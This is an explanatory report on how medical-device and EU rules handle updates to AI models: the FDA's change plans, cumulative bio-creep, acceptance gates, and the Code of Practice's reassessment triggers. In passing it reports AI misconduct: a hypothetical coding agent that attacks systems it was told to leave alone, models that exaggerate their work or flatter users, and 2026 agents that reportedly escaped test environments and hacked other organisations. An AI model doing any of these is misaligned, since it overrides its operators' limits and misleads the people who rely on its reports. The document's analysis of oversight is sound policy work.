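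None of the FDA's six examples involves replacing the entire model. But the guidance allows a plan to include changes to a model's architecture, such as the number of layers in a neural network, if the maker justifies each change. A maker could therefore probably plan to replace one X-ray classifier with another of a named design, if the device kept its intended use and passed the same tests.

Changes are much harder to approve in advance when the software relies on another company's language model. The FDA wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes, and a maker can hardly describe a successor that its supplier has not yet built. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* identifies this as a general weakness of such plans, since they cover only changes that a maker can foresee when it applies, and makers of innovative AI often cannot foresee what will change.

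### How small losses add up

A plan that allows many updates also has to prevent small losses from accumulating. Suppose a test detects 90% of sick patients, and the maker may release any update that detects at most 1 percentage point fewer than the previous version. After ten updates, the test could detect only 80% and miss twice as many sick patients as the original. Statisticians call this *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last.

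Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how this could happen under the FDA's early proposal for such plans. They call an update acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. With a margin of 5 points, a maker could alternate between two kinds of trade:

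| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.00% | 80.00% |
| Update 1 | 77.50% | 81.25% |
| Update 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Update 3 | 76.25% | 80.00% |
| Update 4 | 77.50% | 77.50% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the one before because it gains 1.25 points on one measure and loses 2.5 on the other. But the measure that gains alternates, so after every second update the device is worse on both. This could happen without the maker intending it, for example if it simplifies its software or fits the model too closely to its training data.

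### Which earlier version to compare with

Comparing every update with the original would limit the total decline. In the example of the 1-point margin, sensitivity could never fall below 89%, however many updates the maker released. But the original becomes too low a standard once the product has improved. If sensitivity has risen from 80% to 90%, an update that lowers it to 79% would still pass.

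Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore tested a stricter policy, in which an update must be acceptable compared with *every* version approved so far. The policy also limits errors over the whole sequence of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, a maker who proposes 15 bad updates has about a 54% chance of getting at least one approved, assuming the tests are independent. The researchers instead set an error budget that keeps the expected number of bad approvals to at most 0.2 in any period of 15 proposals. Each test uses up some of the budget, and the maker gets that share back once the test falls outside that period.

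A second version of the policy gives the maker extra budget whenever an update is shown to be better than the last proven improvement. This suits a product that is improving quickly, but it allows occasional mistakes.

They ran each simulation 50 times. In one, the proposals got steadily worse in the alternating way shown above. In another, they improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened and improved every ten rounds. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end:

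| Approval policy | Worsening proposals | Improving, then fluctuating |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, fixed error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, budget grows with improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposal with the last version led to a loss of more than 7 points when the proposals were getting worse. Comparing with the original prevented that loss, but in the second simulation, where the original was weak, this policy approved about 42 updates, including many that were worse than the version they replaced. Only the two strict policies did well in both simulations.

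Their main drawback is delay. When every proposal was 4 points better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the period was 75.3% with the fixed error budget, 77.1% when comparing with the last version, and 79.0% when approving everything.

The strict policies also depend on stable conditions. When the researchers varied the models' ranking over time, the fixed-budget policy approved updates that looked good only temporarily. Its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% when the model was never updated. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, addresses this problem, since patients and medical practice change. Even under stable conditions, the two strict policies could not limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts review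 the product thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

The FDA asks makers to compare each update with both the original and the last version. This is better than either comparison alone, but a product that has risen from 80% to 90% could still slide back to 79% in 1-point steps, because each step passes both comparisons. The FDA also asks makers how they will compare an update with previously validated versions in general, so a plan can include the stricter rule, and the impact assessment has to cover the combined effect of all the changes.

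Many devices reach the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the maker of the new device has to compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the standard only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### Choosing an update and judging it on the same data

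A maker can also misjudge a single update. Developers often try many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Even if all of them are only as good as the current model, some will score higher by chance, and the winner's score will overstate its performance. An evaluator who reuses the same data to decide whether to release the winner will then approve a model that is no better than the current one.

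Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposes an acceptance gate for this problem. In the standard set-up, it has 1,800 labelled cases and 173 candidates, which combine simple models in different proportions and use different thresholds. It works as follows:

1. Divide the cases into three equal parts.
2. Choose the best candidate using two of the parts, and compare it with the current model on the third. Do this three times, so that each part serves once as the judge.
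3. Pool the three comparisons and resample them 20,000 times to see how much the measured gain varies by chance.
4. Accept the update only if the gain exceeds 0.5 points in at least about 95% of the resamples.

If the gate accepts, it chooses the final candidate using all 1,800 cases. Sunaryono then tested the accepted updates on separate data and counted an update as a *false improvement* if it was no better than the current model there. Sunaryono compared the gate with a simple rule that accepts any candidate with a higher score on the data used to choose it.

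| Data | False improvements among accepted updates, simple rule | With BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| 39 supporting datasets, some used to develop the gate | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 further public datasets | 25.6% | 1.0% |

Most of the benefit remains without the elaborate division of the data. On the 11 new datasets, a version that chose and judged on the same cases, but kept the resampling and the 0.5-point margin, had a rate of 2.7%, and the difference from 1.1% could be due to chance. Setting aside a third of the cases as an ordinary test set gave 1.3%. BRIDGE's advantage over such a test set is that it accepts 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates from the same data.

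A more cautious rule also rejects more good updates. For every 100 decisions on the new datasets, the simple rule accepted about 60 updates that truly gained more than 0.5 points, and BRIDGE accepted about 25.

### The clinical test

The clinical test used old records from six sources, including breast screening, intensive care and two national health surveys. Sunaryono scored the models by *net benefit*, in which one correctly flagged patient here offsets four false alarms. None of the 1,199 updates that BRIDGE accepted was a false improvement.

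That result is weaker than it looks. All the simple rule's false improvements came from the two surveys, and the difference between the rules across the six sources was not statistically significant. An earlier run on the same tasks, using a different measure, had failed the study's own standard, and no doctor used any of the models.

The accepted updates also raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, adding about 91 correct flags and 197 false alarms. This is a clear gain by the chosen measure, which counts one correct flag as worth four false alarms. Part of the gain came from lowering a threshold that nobody had set with this measure in mind. But a clinic with enough staff to follow up only 100 patients could not use such an update, so a plan needs a separate limit on false alarms.

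### What general-purpose AI can borrow

Developers of general-purpose models could also fix the tests and pass marks before training a new model, keep old versions for comparison, and limit errors over a series of releases. The paired gates for language models described earlier cover a single decision about two versions, and an error budget would extend them to a series of such decisions.

The plan as a whole is much harder to transfer, because it depends on the product having a known purpose. A feeding-tube checker has one use, but people use a chatbot for thousands of tasks, and a more capable version brings new uses that its developer did not plan. If each new use required a new submission, as predicting instability did in the FDA's example, almost every major release would fall outside its plan.

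Medical tests also have answers that somebody can eventually check. A radiologist can see where a feeding tube is, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot should have refused a request. Developers often use an AI judge for questions like the second, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on plans for pre-approved changes sets no standards for validating such a judge. If a developer uses a judge to select an update, the same judge's approval is poor evidence that the update is better. The paper proposes that makers have updates selected this way evaluated independently by clinical means.

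The FDA is still working out how to regulate generative AI in medicine, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper that is not yet guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists features that the agency thinks may make these devices harder to regulate, including open-ended inputs, variable outputs, and changes to models and prompts. Katten (2026), in an article of the same title, reports that makers may need to monitor both their product and the general-purpose model it uses. Monitoring would help a maker notice when a supplier has replaced the model, but it would not let the maker test the replacement in advance.

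Plans suit the narrow parts of a general-purpose system better. A probe that flags harmful requests has a fixed job, and its operator can label examples. A plan for it might require the operator to reset its threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate after each model update, and to keep the probe only if the share of harmful requests it catches is at most 2 percentage points below the best earlier version's. If the old and new versions are equally good but disagree on 10% of harmful requests, the operator needs about 1,500 labelled examples for an 80% chance of showing that the second condition is met. Attackers also change their methods, so the operator would have to keep collecting new examples and run the earlier versions on them too.

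## European rules on when a new model needs a new safety assessment

In the European Union, the developer of a general-purpose AI model decides whether an update needs a new safety assessment. It must be able to explain that decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. No regulator approves changes to the models in advance, whereas the FDA can do so for medical devices.

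Most leading developers have agreed to follow the rules in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of three parts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. It does not list Meta or DeepSeek. Developers that have not signed must still comply with the Act, but have to show this in another way.

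The chapter covers *systemic risks*, large-scale harms that the most advanced models make possible. Every signatory must assess four of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large numbers of people; and loss of human control over a model. An update that makes a model get more quiz questions wrong would matter under these rules only if it also affected such a risk.

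### Quick tests and full assessments

Throughout a model's life, the developer has to run *lighter-touch evaluations* at trigger points, which it must choose and justify. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training, a stage of development or the addition of a new tool. These evaluations can be automated and do not have to meet the chapter's standards for rigorous evaluation. Depending on the results, the developer may have to investigate further or carry out a full assessment.

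A full assessment has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks and describe how each could lead to harm.
2. Analyse each risk, partly by testing the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria written beforehand.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The developer must finish the safety assessment before it places a model on the market. It sends the results to the AI Office in a *Model Report* but does not have to wait for approval.

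The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. OpenAI planned its GPT-6 releases in autumn 2026 about a month apart, so evaluations of that length would have filled most of the time between them. Developers therefore have a strong reason to reuse earlier work.

The chapter does not require a developer to duplicate parts of a model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of the assessment, which gives no measurable test. Incident records, expert interviews and research on how attackers work are easy to reuse because they do not describe any particular model. The chapter calls this material *model-independent information*.

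Test results are harder to reuse because they came from one version. The glossary treats fine-tuned copies, and copies with different tools or safeguards, as versions of one model, but it does not specify when a successor becomes a new model. A developer that relies on an old result for a new version needs some evidence that the update did not change the tested behaviour.

### What reopens an assessment

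Each Model Report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable. It must also name foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, so the developer commits itself in advance to some reasons for looking again. Under Measure 7.6, the developer has to repeat the assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The examples are:

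- One of the conditions named in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, its *propensities* (how it tends to behave) or its *affordances* (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) have changed materially. Causes include further post-training, new tools and more computation per answer.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
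- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New findings cast doubt on the original tests, or much better tests have become available.

The developer must complete the new assessment before releasing a deliberate change to the model that meets this standard. In other cases, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the assessment.

A developer may also have to reassess its whole safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risks, if a safeguard has become materially less effective. A probe that caught half as many harmful requests after an update could well count, but only if someone had measured the drop.

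Even without such an event, the developer must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update for a model if that model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model.

Whether an update requires a new assessment depends largely on the word "materially". If these rules had applied to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to reassess the flattering update only if it had grounds to expect a material effect on a systemic risk, such as manipulation. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it might have found no such grounds.

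Abraham and Bucknall criticise governance frameworks for using terms like "material change" without measurable thresholds. They propose requiring a full re-evaluation when a model shows a large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability. A measurable drift in the model's answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as the system prompt, a safety classifier or the available tools would require disclosure within a fixed period.

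Fixed thresholds would give the AI Office something definite to check. However, Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that developers could tune their models to the chosen tests while behaviour changed in ways the tests don't measure. They suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use unpublished ones.

### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

Appendix 2 of the chapter reduces a developer's duties for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The earlier model, called the *safe reference model*, must meet three conditions:

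- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed a full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then has to show three things about the new model:

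- It creates no materially different way for the harm to come about, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee.
- It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- It has no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there is no other reasonable ground to think it riskier.

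The developer must leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty and justify its use of the rule in the Model Report. Its duties then change as follows:

| Duty | Most models | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment and Model Report before release | Required | Still required |
| Evaluation by independent outside experts before release | Required, unless the developer searches and finds nobody qualified | Not required for that risk |
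| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required for that risk |
| Updated report every six months | Required for the most capable models | Not required if the rule covers every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risks | Not required |

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this clause as broad and as one of those that keep the Code focused on the most advanced models. A more capable successor will usually score above its predecessor and so fail the benchmark condition. The clause is more useful for smaller models and compressed copies.

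The benchmark condition offers little protection when a model is compressed, because it measures what the model can do. The compressed Qwen model described earlier, which refused far fewer unsafe requests than the original, could meet that condition because it is less capable. Only the third condition, on known differences, would exclude it.

The choice of reference model is another weakness. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, though this matters less as new models surpass the old ones. The appendix also does not require outside experts to have evaluated the reference. So a model that avoided outside evaluation under this rule could apparently become the reference for the next one, and a series of minor increases could add up, like the small losses in medical software.

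If a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the duties it had skipped. With releases a month or two apart, the developer may have replaced the newer model by then.

### An update with the same scores and worse behaviour

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent further so that it gives up less often on difficult tasks. The old version went through a full assessment. The results, which are invented, are:

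| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| Questions about cyberattacks | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Runs in which the agent attacks a system it was told to leave alone | 3% | 12% |

The update meets the benchmark condition. It probably meets the condition on new kinds of harm too, because the old version sometimes attacked forbidden systems and its assessment should have covered this. The new version attacks them four times as often.

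If the developer has run the agent test, the new model fails the third condition, because the change in behaviour is then a known difference in propensity that could foreseeably raise the risk of losing control of the model. The developer would need outside evaluators, and Measure 7.6 would require it to finish a new assessment before release.

A developer that had run only the benchmarks would not *know* of any difference and might claim the exemption in good faith, but the rest of the chapter makes that claim hard to defend. The developer must still run internal evaluations, which have to cover propensities where these are relevant to the risk and give the model the tools it would have in expected use. Training an agent to give up less often is also a good reason to check whether it has started to exceed its authority. On a fair reading, the update does not qualify as similarly safe.

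The developer applies the rule first. If it does so wrongly, it can release the model without outside evaluation or a public summary, which makes the mistake harder to find. The AI Office might still notice, because the Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 12% of agent runs contain an attack, five random runs have a 47% chance of including at least one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but they can only come from tests that were run.

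Milder faults are harder to judge. An agent that exaggerates what it has done, as OpenAI's recent models sometimes did, misleads its users, but its developer could argue that this does not materially raise any systemic risk. The chapter lists misalignment with human intent as a possible source of such risks but sets no threshold for it.

### When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test again

The three developers also publish their own safety frameworks, and these give more weight to changes in capability than to changes in behaviour.

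Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a Risk Report every three to six months rather than for each release. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The invented update is no more capable, so its release would not trigger a separate analysis. The next Risk Report would have to cover it, because these reports include alignment tests of every publicly deployed model. Anthropic may assess similar models together.

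Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of the policy that it once finished a round of evaluations three days late under a three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic covers its legal obligations in separate documents.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the framework it adopted under the Code, and its triggers closely follow Measure 7.6. The difference that matters for the invented update is when a developer can skip the six-monthly report. The Code allows this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, while OpenAI's version requires only that the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Read literally, that means OpenAI could skip the report for a model that had become no more capable but behaved worse. The full framework,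 which the AI Office can see, may be stricter.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework after one of its models came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first deployed externally. Later versions of the model get another assessment if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google DeepMind published the current framework, version 3.1, in April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update introduces "material capability change assessments" to help decide whether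 a new version of a model meets that standard. A model update that only made an agent less obedient would not clearly meet it.

All three companies have signed the Code, so its broader triggers still apply alongside these frameworks. But the frameworks suggest that a developer's routine checks are more likely to detect a stronger model than a less trustworthy one.

### Whether outsiders can identify the tested version

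Before relying on a published assessment, customers and researchers need to know that it describes the model they are using. Two audits from 2026 found that public information is not enough to confirm this.

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers, and only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could use as the one it had evaluated. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version, but some dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. The highest score is a cautious estimate of what a model could do, but it does not show how the released version behaves.

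OpenAI's report on GPT-5 shows the more common problem. It gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a dated version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which dated version produced the results.

Even when a model has a precise name, customers have to trust the developer about what it refers to, because they cannot inspect the weights, system prompt or safety classifiers behind it. The same model can also behave differently on another company's servers. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not have. Of seven hosting companies, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

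Better identification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployed version with a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator who records the code can later check whether the version is still the same.

Outsiders could instead repeat the tests, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to give some outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules. Signatories do not have to give access to a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

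*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) reached a similar result for seven developers and six hosting companies. None publicly provided everything needed to connect a published evaluation to the system in use: a named version in the evaluation, a matching identifier that customers can see, and a clear account of which changes lead to re-evaluation. The researchers also tested deployed systems and found that behaviour could vary with language, hosting service and date. Without a link to a particular version, they could not tell what caused the differences.

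Both audits cover public information. In Abraham and Bucknall's, one person did the original scoring and a co-author checked the evidence. The AI Office receives more information, because a Model Report must describe the versions on the market, how their risks and safeguards differ, and how their test scores compare. Each update must also list its changes. The AI Office may therefore know which version a developer tested when the public does not, although it also starts from the developer's own account.

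### The Commission's powers and their use

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Enforcement begins in 2027 for models already on the market when the rules took effect, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can investigate suspected violations and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

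The Commission has not publicly used these powers against a developer for failing to reassess an updated model. Its best-known inquiry concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke out of test environments in summer 2026 and hacked other organisations. It asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing their replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January.

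The inquiry could still affect reassessment. Under Measure 7.6, a serious incident involving a model or a similar one is one ground for reopening its assessment, so the Commission could ask whether the companies updated their reports on related models already on the market. But the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.
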